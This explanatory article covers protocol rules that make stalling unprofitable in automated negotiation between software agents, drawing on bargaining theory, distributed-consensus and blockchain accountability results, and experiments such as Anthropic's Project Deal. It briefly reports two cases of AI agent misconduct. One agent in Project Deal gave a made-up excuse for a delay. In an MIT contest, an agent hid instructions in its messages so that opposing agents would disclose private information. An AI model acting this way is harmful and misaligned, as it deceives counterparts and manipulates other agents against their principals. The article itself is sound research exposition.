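# Rules in automated negotiation that make delay unprofitable whatever its cause

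## Automated negotiation and how delay can pay

In automated negotiation, software agents exchange offers and settle the terms of a deal. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose money or goods are at stake. Economists developed much of the theory to explain haggling between people, and computer scientists later adapted it to electronic trade. Dave de Jonge's *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), a free textbook that its author is still extending, comes with a negotiation simulator and code examples.

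An agent in an automated negotiation is stalling when it deliberately delays a reply because waiting is likely to improve its deal. An agent can also be late because its model is slow or a message went missing, and the two cases often look identical to the other agent. A designer who cannot tell them apart can still write the rules so that a late reply gains its sender nothing, whatever caused the delay. A few basic ideas about bargaining help explain how well such rules work and how much they harm agents that are late through no fault of their own.

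### Two agents and a surplus of 100

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $400 for a refurbished printer and the seller would accept $300 or more. These limits are their reservation values, the worst price at which each would still deal. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $100 gap is the surplus, the total value that the deal creates and the parties divide. At $350 each side gets $50, while at $380 the seller gets $80 and the buyer $20. If the talks fail, each party gets its disagreement outcome, which here is $0.

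Two agents usually negotiate a price by alternating offers. One opens, and the other can accept, name a different price, or walk away. Accepting closes the deal at the last price named, while walking away leaves both sides with their disagreement outcomes. Naming a new price passes the turn back to the first agent, which then has the same three options. For example, the buyer's agent might open at 320, the seller's agent might answer with 380, and the two might meet at 350 within a few minutes. This prompt deal, which gives each side a gain of 50, is the baseline for measuring what a delay gains.

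The protocol is the rules that set who may send which message and when, and what happens if they don't. A strategy is how an agent acts within those rules, including how high it opens, how quickly it concedes and when it stops. A neutral program called the referee receives the messages, keeps time and applies the protocol.

How much strategy matters depends on the protocol. *Automated negotiation*, an overview of the field, points out that under some auction rules strategic behaviour is pointless and an agent should simply bid its true reservation value. In the standard example, the Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding below one's true value cannot lower the price one pays, and it can lose the auction. Nobody has to detect or punish dishonest bids, because bidders gain nothing from them. Rules against stalling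 aim to make delay unprofitable in the same way.

The textbook form of alternating offers does not account for how long an agent takes to move. Turns are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at each turn one agent must make one of its three moves. On a real network, an agent can also send nothing, for a second or for a day. If the protocol has no rule for silence, every agent can use it as a fourth move without penalty.

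### Agents that already trade for people

Language-model agents, programs built on the same kind of model as a chatbot, have bargained like this over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small classified market that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each person about what they would sell or buy and at what price, and an agent with a budget of $100 then traded on that person's behalf in the office messaging system. The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. They negotiated in ordinary language, with no preset protocol, and never went back to their principals for approval.

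One of the sales closely followed the alternating-offers model. The seller's agent asked about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent proposed $55, the seller's agent countered with $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and in another copy a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The bike sold both times, but the lower price shifted $27 of surplus from the seller to the buyer. Gaps like this were hard for participants to notice, and they rated the weaker and stronger models' deals as equally fair.

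The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), was a book exchange. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent onto a trading floor. Anthropic then re-ran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 employees took part, and agents told to be ruthless scored 0.02 points higher than agents told to look after the other side as well. A stronger model added 0.12 points. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* explains that the scale runs from 0 to 1, so both effects are modest, though the model's effect was six times as large as that of the instructions.

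That comparison offers only indirect evidence about the simplest remedy for stalling, which is to tell agents to answer promptly. The instructions in these experiments concerned toughness and consideration, not speed. A principal who benefits from stalling also has no reason to tell its agent to be prompt, whereas the protocol binds both sides whatever their principals prefer.

Project Deal is also not much of a guide to how often agents would stall. The market software looped through the agents at random and let each one act in turn, so an agent had little control over its timing. The principals were colleagues, and Anthropic concedes that it did not make the market especially competitive. Competition brings out other conduct, including tactics that take far more ingenuity than stalling. Clubic reports that in an MIT contest with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, one of the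 most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that got its opponents to disclose private information.

### How stalling can pay

One way to profit from delay is to outlast a party that loses more by waiting. Say the seller pays $10 a day to store the printer, while the buyer loses nothing by waiting. The buyer's agent takes a full day over every reply. If the seller's agent expects the price to take three more days to reach $350, storage will take $30 of the $50 it is holding out for, so it would do equally well by accepting $320 now. Selling at $320 instead of $350 raises the buyer's share from $50 to $80, solely because the buyer's agent replied slowly.

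A fixed deadline gives an agent a second way to profit from delay. Suppose the referee closes the negotiation at noon. The buyer's agent says nothing until a few seconds before, then offers 310. The seller's agent has no time to make a counteroffer, so it must accept a share of 10 or get nothing. It may refuse, out of principle or because its designer anticipated the trick. But if it accepts with a probability of 0.8, the buyer's expected share is 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is 22 more than from the prompt deal. The delay is profitable whenever the probability of acceptance is above 5/9.

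Waiting can also pay when prices elsewhere may change while an offer stands. Suppose the seller's agent offers a printer for 350. Similar printers sell for 350 in other shops, but by tomorrow that price will be either 320 or 380, with equal chances. If the buyer's agent waits and the price falls, it buys elsewhere and its principal gains 80. If the price rises, it accepts the seller's offer and its principal gains 50. The average gain is 65, which is 15 more than from accepting today. In financial terms, the seller has given the buyer an option, the right to buy at a fixed price with no duty to do so, without charging for it.

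A buyer may also delay to block somebody else's deal. While the seller's agent holds the printer for one buyer, it turns others away. If the buyer is a print shop and its competitor needs that same printer this week, keeping the competitor waiting might be worth 60 to the shop. This case is hard for a designer to handle because the gain comes from outside the deal's surplus of 100. The shop stood to get only 50 from the deal itself, so it would come out ahead even if the deal collapsed. A protocol cannot deter this kind of delay if its heaviest penalty is the loss of the deal.

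### Innocent causes of the same silence

An innocent delay is one that the agent did not choose. Many language models reason at length before they answer, and an unusual or complicated offer may require more reasoning, so the most important replies can take the longest. An agent may also depend on outside tools, such as a price database or a calendar, and have to wait when one fails. The company that hosts the model may have an outage. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context limit. If a long negotiation reaches that limit, the agent has to condense or drop earlier material before it can continue.

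Messages also get lost. If a reply is lost, the agent that sent it looks late even though it answered promptly. If an offer is lost, the agent it was meant for has no record that a reply is due.

The last innocent cause of delay is that an agent may need its principal's consent before it accepts a price, and the principal may be asleep. Project Deal avoided this by letting agents close deals alone, but Anthropic states that it does not recommend running agents that way in the real world. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic is now considering how often agents should consult their users during a negotiation. Each consultation adds a pause, and the agent on the other side, which sees only that no reply has arrived, often cannot find out why.

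### What "unprofitable" means

Let h stand for the state of a negotiation at some point: the offers so far, the time left, and whatever the agent knows about its opponent and the market. Let d be the length of a delay. G(h, d) is the gain that the agent can expect from waiting for d instead of sending its best prompt reply, before any penalty. C(h, d) is the cost that it can expect the protocol to attach to that delay. The protocol makes delay unprofitable if

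G(h, d) ≤ C(h, d) for every h and every d greater than 0.

In words, the expected gain from waiting is no greater than the cost the protocol attaches to it, at every point and for every length of delay. It is enough for the two to be equal, because the agent then has nothing to gain by stalling.

This standard is stricter than limiting delay or charging for it. Suppose that at some point in the printer negotiation the buyer's agent could gain 3 by waiting five minutes, 10 by waiting ten minutes and 12 by waiting twenty. The table shows what the agent would keep, after any charge, under three rules.

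| Length of delay | Gain before any charge | Ten-minute limit, no charge | Flat charge of 4 | Charge of 1 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 12 | ruled out | 8 | −8 |

Under the ten-minute limit, the seller knows that no wait can exceed ten minutes, but the buyer's agent waits the full ten minutes and keeps the 10. The flat charge ends the five-minute stall, but longer stalls are still profitable. It also gives a staller a reason to wait longer, because further waiting adds nothing to the charge once the agent has incurred it. Only the per-minute charge meets the standard, and so far only at this one point in the talks.

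The rule fails in the last moments before noon. As in the earlier example, a two-minute silence that leaves no time for a counter-offer can bring an expected gain of 22 for a charge of 2. The definition therefore covers every point in the negotiation. An agent that can choose when to stall will choose the moment when the charge is smallest compared with the gain, and a rule that works only on average would still let it profit then.

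The cost in this definition has to fall on the late party. Harm to the agent left waiting, such as storage fees for a seller, strengthens the staller's position and so counts as part of the gain. The designer of a protocol seldom knows G, because it depends on rival offers, price movements and the other side's deadlines, most of which the parties keep private. The designer therefore has to base the cost on the largest plausible gain, which means overcharging for most delays. A gain that comes from blocking a rival can exceed the surplus of the deal.

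### Cause-blind rules and excuse rules

A cause-blind rule bases the consequence of a late reply on how late it is, not on why. Under a cause-blind charge of 1 per minute, an agent that answers ten minutes late pays 10, whether it was stalling or its model provider had an outage. An excuse rule lifts or reduces the consequence when an agent shows an innocent cause, for instance with the provider's public notice of the outage. This is more lenient towards unlucky agents, but it requires attribution, or establishing who or what caused the delay.

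An agent's own explanation for a delay is weak evidence of its cause. During Project Deal, one agent returned to a conversation about an outing with a colleague's dog and wrote that "life got busy with moving into my new place", though it had no new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person writing online, and there is no sign that the agent stood to gain from the story. If agents give false excuses even when nothing depends on them, a referee has little reason to trust their explanations when money is at stake.

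Five kinds of rules can attach a consequence to lateness. An overall deadline limits the whole negotiation, in rounds or in clock time. Limits on replies either set a deadline for each reply or give each party a time budget, a total amount of thinking time to spread over its replies, as on a chess clock. Shrinking value multiplies the deal's value by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each period that passes. A default on silence is an outcome the protocol imposes when a reply does not arrive in time, such as counting the last offer as accepted or as refused. A deposit is money that a party puts up beforehand and loses if it is late or withdraws.

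## Why the cause of a delay often cannot be established

An excuse rule works only if somebody can find out why a reply is late. Suppose the seller's agent offers the printer for 380 at 11:40 and has received no reply by 11:50. The buyer's agent may have crashed. It may still be working out its answer, or it may have one ready and be holding it back. Or the network may have lost a message through no fault of the buyer's agent. In all four cases, the seller's agent can observe only that it sent an offer and received no reply for ten minutes.

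A program can act only on what it has received, so if it receives the same messages at the same times in two different histories, it will do the same thing in both. Computer scientists call such histories indistinguishable. Sending a follow-up message doesn't establish the cause of a delay, because the network can lose that message too, and an agent that is stalling can reply that it is still thinking.

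A known limit on delays would help establish the cause. If every message arrives within two seconds and every working agent answers within thirty seconds, a silence of more than 34 seconds shows that the other agent isn't working as it should. Such a limit is hard to set for agents built on language models, because their thinking time varies so much from one offer to the next. Even a perfect limit would not distinguish an agent that has crashed from one that is unwilling to answer.

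### Two classic results

A network is asynchronous if nothing limits how long a message or a computation may take. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proves that in such a network every protocol for agreeing on a yes-or-no value can run forever, even if only one of the participating programs is faulty.

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, traced results of this kind to the difficulty of telling a crashed program from a very slow one. They proposed the failure detector, a component that lists programs suspected of having crashed and may be wrong about them. They proved that programs can reach agreement even with detectors that make infinitely many mistakes.

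A protocol can sometimes act on a program's silence without knowing what caused it. In an agreement protocol, a false suspicion does little harm because the other programs can carry on and drop the suspicion later. But if the protocol fines the suspect, a false suspicion takes money from an innocent principal.

### What it takes to prove who stalled

Blockchains face a similar problem with money at stake. The computers that run a blockchain, called nodes, vote on which transactions to record, and if too many votes are missing, the system halts. If a node signs two contradictory votes, the signatures prove its misconduct, but a withheld vote leaves no such evidence. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) shows when the nodes can still prove who caused a halt.

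The proof is a certificate of guilt, a message that could exist only if the node it names broke the protocol. This holds as long as network faults and dishonest nodes stay within stated limits.

The method builds on Tendermint, a voting protocol that runs in short rounds. In each round a randomly chosen leader proposes a block of transactions, which takes effect if more than two-thirds of the nodes approve it in each of two votes. Lewis-Pye and colleagues lengthened the pauses between votes and added a third vote, in which a node confirms that the transactions it was waiting for have gone through. Every node keeps publishing a signed record of what it has received and when.

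The longer pauses let a node work out what the others must have known. Let Δ be the longest that a message takes while the network is working normally. Honest nodes pass on everything they receive, so a message that has reached one of them by time t will have reached them all by t + Δ. If the message obliged a node to vote and that node's vote doesn't arrive in time, the others blame the node. Honest nodes therefore never blame each other while the network is working normally. If an honest leader's proposal fails in a round under these conditions, all the honest nodes blame the same culprits, who make up at least a third of all nodes.

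During a network fault, however, any node can be blamed, and nobody knows for certain which rounds had a fault. The method therefore combines evidence from many rounds. Suppose it examines ten batches of rounds, and the network was faulty in at most four. A majority could have blamed an honest node only in those four, so a node that a majority blamed in six batches must be dishonest. This count sometimes identifies no dishonest node. The full method first discards any batch whose list of suspects overlaps too little with the lists from other batches, and then it nearly always identifies at least one. Each node broadcasts its accusations, and accusations against the same node from more than half of all nodes form the certificate.

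Let x be the share of the time for which the network is unreliable, measured over any sufficiently long period. Let n be the number of nodes and f the number that are adversarial, meaning that they don't follow the protocol. For protocols that also meet the usual safety standards, Lewis-Pye and colleagues proved that the nodes can hold somebody accountable for a halt if and only if

x < 1/2 and f < n/2.

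In words, the network must be unreliable less than half the time, and fewer than half the nodes may be adversarial.

The limit on nodes follows from comparing two cases. In the first, half the nodes crash, the system halts, and the other half produce a certificate against one of the crashed nodes. In the second, the nodes that crashed in the first case are honest and working, but the other half ignore them and otherwise behave exactly as before. The other half can then produce the same certificate against an honest node.

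The limit on the network comes from feigned outages. In one history, group B pretends to be cut off for the first half of the period, and then a real fault cuts off group A for the second half. In another history, a real fault cuts off B for the first half, and then A pretends to be cut off. The honest nodes receive the same messages at the same times in both histories, so any certificate that convicts a guilty member of B in the first history would also convict that member in the second, where it is innocent.

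Even within these limits, the proof is slow. Lewis-Pye and colleagues consider tens of hours a plausible length for the period over which the nodes gather evidence, and the certificate can take two more such periods to appear. Most negotiations over a printer would be finished by then. The certificate also doesn't establish intent, despite the word "guilt". The theory counts a crashed node as adversarial because it has stopped following the protocol, so the certificate shows only that the fault lay with the node rather than the network. An agent whose model provider had an outage would be found just as guilty as one that was stalling.

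### Two parties and no witnesses

In a negotiation between two agents, a single suspect is half of the participants, and there are no witnesses to outvote it. The theorem concerns protocols that keep many nodes in agreement on a shared record, so it applies here only by analogy, but the role-swapping argument carries over. Suppose the seller's agent shows an arbitrator a log containing an offer at 11:40 and no reply. The buyer's agent may never have answered, or it may have answered within seconds and the seller's agent deleted the reply. The log is the same in both cases, so an arbitrator who rules against the buyer in the first will also do so in the second.

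*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) encounters the same problem in studying whether blockchains can punish attackers without harming honest participants. In one of its proofs, two groups have equal resources, and one pretends it never heard from the other. Anyone who arrives later cannot tell which group is honest, so a protocol that fines the guilty group would also fine that group if the roles were reversed and it were innocent.

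Adding more participants doesn't necessarily help establish who caused a delay. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies nodes that go silent toward some of their peers while behaving normally toward the rest. It assumes that each node sees only its own connections and that up to f nodes may be lying. No protocol can then guarantee to convict a node that is silent toward f or fewer honest peers without risking the conviction of an honest node. This is true even if the network delivers every message on time, because outsiders cannot tell whether the sender withheld a message or the receiver is pretending it never arrived. In one example with 31 nodes, a node could ignore ten honest peers indefinitely and would be convicted only if it ignored an eleventh, whereas a stalling negotiator has to ignore only one.

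When every message passes through a trusted referee, the seller's agent can no longer delete a reply and claim that none came, because the referee has its own copy. But the referee can observe only its own connection to each agent. If no reply arrives from the buyer's agent, the referee cannot determine whether that agent is stalling, has crashed, or sent a reply that got lost on the way.

### The argument for ignoring the cause

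The case for cause-blind rules starts from this limit on what the referee can know. It has four premises:

1. The referee sees when a reply arrives, but not why it arrives then.
2. If an excuse lowers the penalty and is cheap to feign, stalling agents will feign it.
3. A rule based only on arrival times treats a stalling agent and an unlucky one alike, so a feigned excuse gains nothing.
4. If every late reply pays less than a prompt one under that rule, stalling stops paying.

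If all four conditions hold, the protocol can make stalling unprofitable without anyone having to decide who was at fault. Ethereum, a large blockchain, already works roughly this way when it reduces the deposits of nodes that stop taking part.

In the earlier example with a noon deadline, a last-minute silence brought the buyer an expected gain of 22, so a charge of 25 would deter it. Now suppose the referee waives the charge for agents with a good excuse, feigning an excuse costs 1, and the referee believes a feigned excuse four times out of five. The buyer's expected cost of stalling falls to 1 + 0.2 × 25 = 6, so stalling is profitable again, with an expected net gain of 16. To deter it, the referee would have to raise the charge to 105, which is more than the entire surplus of the deal. An innocent agent whose excuse the referee wrongly rejected would have to pay that too.

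### When there is evidence of the cause

The referee sometimes has evidence beyond arrival times. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of research on Tendermint, describes several ways to trace a missing message. Participants can publish signed records of what they have received, or post messages to an outside ledger that dates every entry. Both rely on a known limit on network delay, so a message still missing after that limit is the sender's responsibility. The table applies these ideas to a negotiation and adds public outage records.

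| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt for an offer | The offer arrived | Why no reply followed |
| Outside ledger that dates messages | When an agent posted its reply | Why it didn't post sooner |
| Known limit on network delay | The network didn't cause the delay | Whether the agent stalled, crashed or was still thinking |
| Model provider's outage record | The provider had a fault at the time | Whether the agent would otherwise have answered promptly |

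A signed receipt stops the buyer's agent from claiming that the offer never came. But the agent can withhold the receipt, and a missing receipt, like a missing reply, may have been either lost or held back. An outage record is good evidence for an innocent agent, but an agent that is stalling may also be able to use it if an outage occurs while it is holding back its answer.

In the system that Cheng and colleagues built, a node that claims to have received a vote can be made to produce the signed vote, but it has no comparable way to prove that it received nothing. Many excuses for lateness are also claims that something didn't happen, which makes them much harder to check: the offer didn't arrive, the price database returned no result, or the principal hasn't answered.

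Mistakes are also common when the evidence comes from other participants' reports. In tests by Cheng and colleagues with 2% of messages lost, 91.2% of honest nodes were wrongly convicted when f + 1 accusations were enough to convict. Requiring accusations from a majority reduced this to 0.002%. A majority rule cannot help when there are only two negotiators, because each can be accused only by the other.

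Some excuses are easier to fake than others. An agent can fake a lost connection by sending nothing for a while, but forging an outage record signed by its model provider would be far harder. Much of the argument against excuses therefore does not apply to a rule that accepts only evidence that is hard to forge. But such a rule excludes the many innocent agents that have no such evidence.

### When somebody else makes the reply late

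A charge based on arrival times deters stalling only if agents largely control when their replies arrive. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi describe a case where agents lack that control. Blockchains built with the Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for Tendermint, suspend a node whose votes are missing from too many recent blocks, and can also confiscate part of its deposit. They do this without evidence of why the votes are missing. But the leader that proposes the next block chooses which votes to record, as long as it includes more than two-thirds of them. It can leave out a vote that arrived on time, which makes an honest node look absent. Without a reliable limit on network delay, nobody can tell this omission from a late message.

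An attacker can also slow down the victim itself. The survey reports a test on a four-node network in which an attacker targeted each round's leader with a denial-of-service attack, which blocks a machine's communications or overloads it. Of 1,000 rounds, 92.5% timed out. If the protocol had charged leaders for lateness, it would have charged the victims of the attack.

A negotiator may be able to cause a delay without attacking anything. The seller's agent could attach hundreds of pages of conditions to its offer to keep the buyer's agent reading for a long time. It could also make an offer that needs the buyer's personal consent when it is the middle of the night for the buyer.

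Which delays are charged also depends on when the referee starts the clock. If it starts when the referee forwards the offer, the buyer's agent is charged for any delay in delivery. If it starts when the buyer's agent confirms receipt, the agent can gain time by confirming late. Even under a rule that ignores the cause of a delay, the referee may therefore have to determine whether somebody else made an agent late. This problem is worst when the late party's charge goes to its opponent, who then earns money by slowing it down.

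### When the penalty is too small or never applies

The fourth premise fails if the staller gains enough outside the negotiation. The print shop that blocked its competitor would still be 10 ahead after losing the deal. Losing a deposit of 15 as well would leave it 5 worse off, but the designer would have to know about the competitor to choose that figure. Budish and colleagues list designers of competing systems and unfriendly governments among the possible attackers of a blockchain, and such attackers may gain far more than any deposit is worth.

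Proving that the shop stalled on purpose wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because the protocol couldn't take more than the shop has at stake in it. Proof would help if it led to a penalty outside the protocol, such as a lawsuit or a ban from the marketplace. This is one reason to keep good records even under a rule that ignores the cause of a delay.

A rule on late replies also doesn't stop an agent from prolonging the talks with prompt replies. The buyer's agent could answer every offer within a second but raise its bid by only one cent each time, and the talks could go on for days. To prevent that, the protocol has to limit the length of the whole negotiation or penalize each further round.

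## One deadline for the whole negotiation

If the parties haven't agreed by the overall deadline, the referee closes the talks and both get their disagreement outcomes. The referee doesn't have to find out why anyone was late. The rule also limits how long an agent can drag out the talks with prompt but tiny concessions.

The limit can take several forms. NegMAS, a Python library for simulating negotiations, has seven settings for it, all off by default.

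| Setting | What it limits |
|---|---|
| n_steps | Number of rounds |
| time_limit | Total seconds |
| hidden_time_limit | Total seconds, without telling the agents |
| pend | Sets a chance that the talks end at any round |
| pend_per_second | Sets a chance that the talks end in any second |
| step_time_limit | Seconds for one round |
| negotiator_time_limit | Total seconds for one agent |

One setting limits a single round, and another limits one agent's total time. The other five end the talks for both sides at the same time.

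A limit on rounds alone doesn't limit delay, because an agent with ten rounds can still take a day over each turn. Setting the limit in seconds caps the delay but doesn't determine which agent makes the last offer.

### The power of the last offer

Game theorists solve a negotiation with a known final round by working backwards from the end. Suppose the printer negotiation has three rounds, prices are in whole dollars, and the seller's agent makes the offers in rounds 1 and 3. In round 3 it can ask for 399, and the buyer's agent will accept because a gain of 1 is better than a gain of 0. In round 2 the buyer's agent makes the offer, but it also has to offer 399 because the seller's agent can gain 99 by waiting for round 3. The seller's agent can therefore ask for 399 in round 1, and the buyer's agent gains nothing by refusing. With four rounds, the buyer's agent would make the last offer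 and the price would be 301.

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, give the general formula. If the surplus is 1, the deadline is n rounds and δ is the discount factor, the agent that moves first gets

1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … ± δⁿ⁻¹.

When δ is 1, this sum alternates between 1 and 0, so the agent with the last turn gets everything. When value shrinks by a tenth each round, the advantage of having the last turn fades as the talks get longer. Out of 100, the first mover gets 10 in a two-round negotiation and 91 in a three-round one. With ten rounds the first mover gets 34, and with eleven, 69.

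An agent gains nothing by replying slowly in this model. The order of turns is fixed, so response time doesn't change who gets the last turn, and the two sides agree in the first round anyway. A designer who finds the result unfair can draw lots for the last turn, which gives each side an expected share of 50.

### Making an offer the last one by waiting

With a single deadline for the whole negotiation, an agent gains by replying slowly because it can make its offer the last one. In the earlier example with a noon deadline, the buyer's agent did this by waiting until the last few seconds to offer 310. Economists call such a take-it-or-leave-it offer an ultimatum.

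How long an agent is exposed to this depends on its speed. Suppose either side needs half a second to accept an offer, and the seller's agent needs three seconds to make a counter-offer. If the buyer's agent makes an offer in the last 3.5 seconds, the seller's agent cannot counter it in time for the buyer's agent to accept. If the seller's agent needs 40 seconds because its model reasons before responding, that period grows to 40.5 seconds. An overall deadline can therefore favour a fast agent that stalls over a slow one that is responding as quickly as it can.

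The referee could stop taking new offers at 11:55 and leave five minutes for acceptances. This would give a slow agent time to consider the final offer. But the buyer's agent could still issue an ultimatum by sending an offer just before 11:55, too late for a counter-offer.

Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, tested whether people exploit a deadline in this way. Ninety-six people, mostly students, each played 25 games over networked computers, with a randomly chosen partner every time. In each game, a proposer and a responder had 25 tokens to divide, worth five cents each. Only the proposer could make offers, and each offer had to be higher than the last. The responder could accept, reject or wait. If the proposer gave up, both got nothing.

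If both players care only about money and there is no deadline, the responder should be able to hold out for 24 tokens, because the proposer would always rather raise its offer than get nothing. With a deadline, the proposer can instead wait until the last second and offer a single token, which the responder will accept because no better offer can follow.

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
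|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted offer, in tokens | 13.34 | 11.48 | 10.52 |
| Games that ended in a deal | 87% | 80% | 78% |
| Proposer's average gain per game | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Responder's average gain per game | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The average gains include failed games as zeros. With the one-minute deadline, proposers gained about 1.1 tokens more per game than with no deadline, and responders gained about 3.4 fewer. Their combined gain fell by about 2.3 tokens because more games ended without a deal.

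Proposers got their advantage by waiting. In the one-minute games, 87.5% of deals were made in the last ten seconds, and in the three-minute games, 75.6% were made in the last twenty. Without a deadline, 42% were made in the first forty seconds. Responders generally accepted within a few seconds of the final offer, so proposers caused most of the delay.

Gneezy and colleagues also ran a version in which the proposer could leave one responder for another. In that version, a three-minute deadline reduced the average accepted offer from 10.60 tokens to 8.45. Players waited longer as they gained experience, and the average fell to 7.07 in the last five games.

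These effects fall well short of the theory's prediction that the responder would end up with one token. People often refuse a lopsided offer even when refusing costs them money, and proposers seem to allow for that. A program that accepts any positive gain would not refuse such an offer, so a late ultimatum could work better against it than it did against these students.

The deadline effect is the rush of deals just before a deadline. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker studied it in experiments published in 1988. According to Gneezy and colleagues, it seems to be far more consistent across different bargaining conditions than other features of the outcome. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

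Shortening the deadline doesn't necessarily make people bargain more efficiently. Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019), in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, found that opening proposals and concessions were much the same under short and long deadlines, but shorter deadlines led to more failed negotiations and fewer equal splits.

### When messages take an unpredictable time

An agent that plans to send its offer with one second left needs to know how long the offer will take to arrive. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) models what happens when it doesn't know. Players can wait on purpose before making an offer, and each offer then takes a random time to arrive, with every delay up to a maximum equally likely. The model therefore includes both stalling and innocent delay.

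Variable message delays considerably change the odds that a late ultimatum will work. Suppose a message is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 10 seconds. An offer sent with two seconds left has an 80% chance of missing the deadline. An offer sent with ten seconds left is certain to arrive, but on average it leaves five seconds for a reply, and a counter-offer sent then would have an even chance of arriving in time.

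The recipient can use that chance to make a counter-demand. Suppose the buyer's agent offers the seller a share of 10 but would agree to give the seller 90 if the seller's agent demanded it in time. With t seconds left, the demand arrives in time with probability t/10, so it is worth 9t on average. This is more than 10 whenever more than about 1.1 seconds remain. The buyer's ultimatum therefore works only if it arrives in the last 1.1 seconds, which has at most a one in nine chance of happening.

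Ma and Manove found an equilibrium for the full game, in which each player can keep answering the other. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only its own. In this one, players deliberately wait at first, then make offers that the other side rejects, and finally reach a late deal or sometimes miss the deadline. The expected division of the surplus is close to even.

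Random delay removes most of the advantage of making the last offer, but both players still stall and lose some deals that would have benefited them both. An even split is therefore poor evidence that nobody stalled.

*Bargaining with Deadlines and Random Delays* (Ma and Manove, 1990) describes an earlier version of the model in which the time needed to consider an offer is also random. This version more closely fits a language model whose reasoning time varies from one offer to the next. Players make early offers that the other side rejects. They too reach deals late, divide the surplus almost evenly and sometimes miss the deadline.

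### When each party has its own deadline

The parties often have deadlines that the referee didn't set. The buyer may need a printer by 3 pm, while the seller can wait until 5 pm, and neither knows the other's limit. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) proved in *Bargaining with Deadlines* that when software agents in this position can make and accept offers at any moment, the only equilibrium is for both to wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent that faces it concedes everything. Here the buyer's agent would wait until 3 pm and then pay the seller's full price of 400.

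Any offer to split the surplus reveals weakness. If the buyer's agent proposes 350 at noon, the seller's agent can infer that the buyer is probably short of time, so it does better to wait. If the seller's agent accepts instead, the buyer's agent learns that it offered too much and could have outlasted the seller. So each agent offers the other either the whole surplus or none of it.

Impatience usually makes no difference to this result. An agent's payoff doesn't depend on its discount factor or its attitude to risk, so a moderate loss of value over time would not get the agents to settle sooner. In *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings studied agents that concede gradually as time passes. The party with the later deadline also gets the entire price surplus there, but each side's payoff still depends on how much value it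 loses or gains over time.

Sandholm and Vulkan also designed a protocol that produces their outcome in dominant strategies, meaning that each agent, like a bidder in a Vickrey auction, has a best choice whatever the other does. The protocol simplifies the agents' decisions, but the party with the earlier deadline still gets nothing.

A referee can prevent this waiting contest by closing the talks before either agent's private deadline. If the talks end at noon, the seller gains nothing from being able to wait until 5 pm. But both agents then know they share a deadline, and each has a reason to hold back its offer until just before noon.

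### An agent that loses count of the rounds

A late ultimatum works because the recipient knows that no better offer can follow. An agent doesn't know this if it has lost count of the rounds, for example because it dropped the early part of a long negotiation after reaching its context limit. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) shows that losing count can strengthen an agent's position.

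In Wittbrodt's basic model, one player makes all the offers and can propose only two possible deals. The other player can accept or refuse but cannot tell which round it is in. Suppose the seller's agent can ask for either 380, which gives the seller 80 of the surplus and the buyer 20, or 340, which gives the seller 40 and the buyer 60. There are two rounds, and waiting costs nothing. If both agents could keep count of the rounds, the seller's agent would ask for 380 and the buyer's agent would accept at once.

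If the buyer's agent loses count, that prompt sale at 380 is still one possible equilibrium. In another, the buyer's agent would refuse 380 whenever it was offered, because it would assume the talks had just begun. The seller's agent expects this and asks for 340 straight away, which raises the buyer's share from 20 to 60.

In the remaining equilibrium, both agents randomize. The buyer's agent accepts 380 half the time. The seller's agent asks for 380 in the first round and, if refused, drops to 340 in the second round one time in three. When the buyer's agent is asked for 380, it has a three-in-four chance of being in the first round, where it might still get a better offer, so refusing is reasonable. One negotiation in six fails. On average the seller gets 60, the buyer gets about 23, and about 17 is lost in failed talks. Compared with the outcome when the buyer's agent has a perfect memory,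 the buyer is only 3 better off and the seller is 20 worse off.

An agent with a good memory can get the same benefit by committing to a rule for accepting offers. Wittbrodt proves that the forgetful player acts just like one that chooses such a rule beforehand and applies it in every round. A union committee with a fixed mandate, for example, could know how much time was left and still have to refuse a poor offer at the last minute. A principal could give an agent a similar instruction, though it would discourage ultimatums only if the other side knew about it.

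The advantage is weaker when the parties haggle over an exact price. If the proposer can offer any split, doesn't base its offers on earlier ones, and faces even slight discounting, it keeps the whole surplus and the players agree at once. The proposer can always make a slightly smaller concession now instead of a large one later. Losing count is therefore more likely to help an agent choosing between a few fixed packages than one negotiating the price of a printer.

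### How long the talks should last

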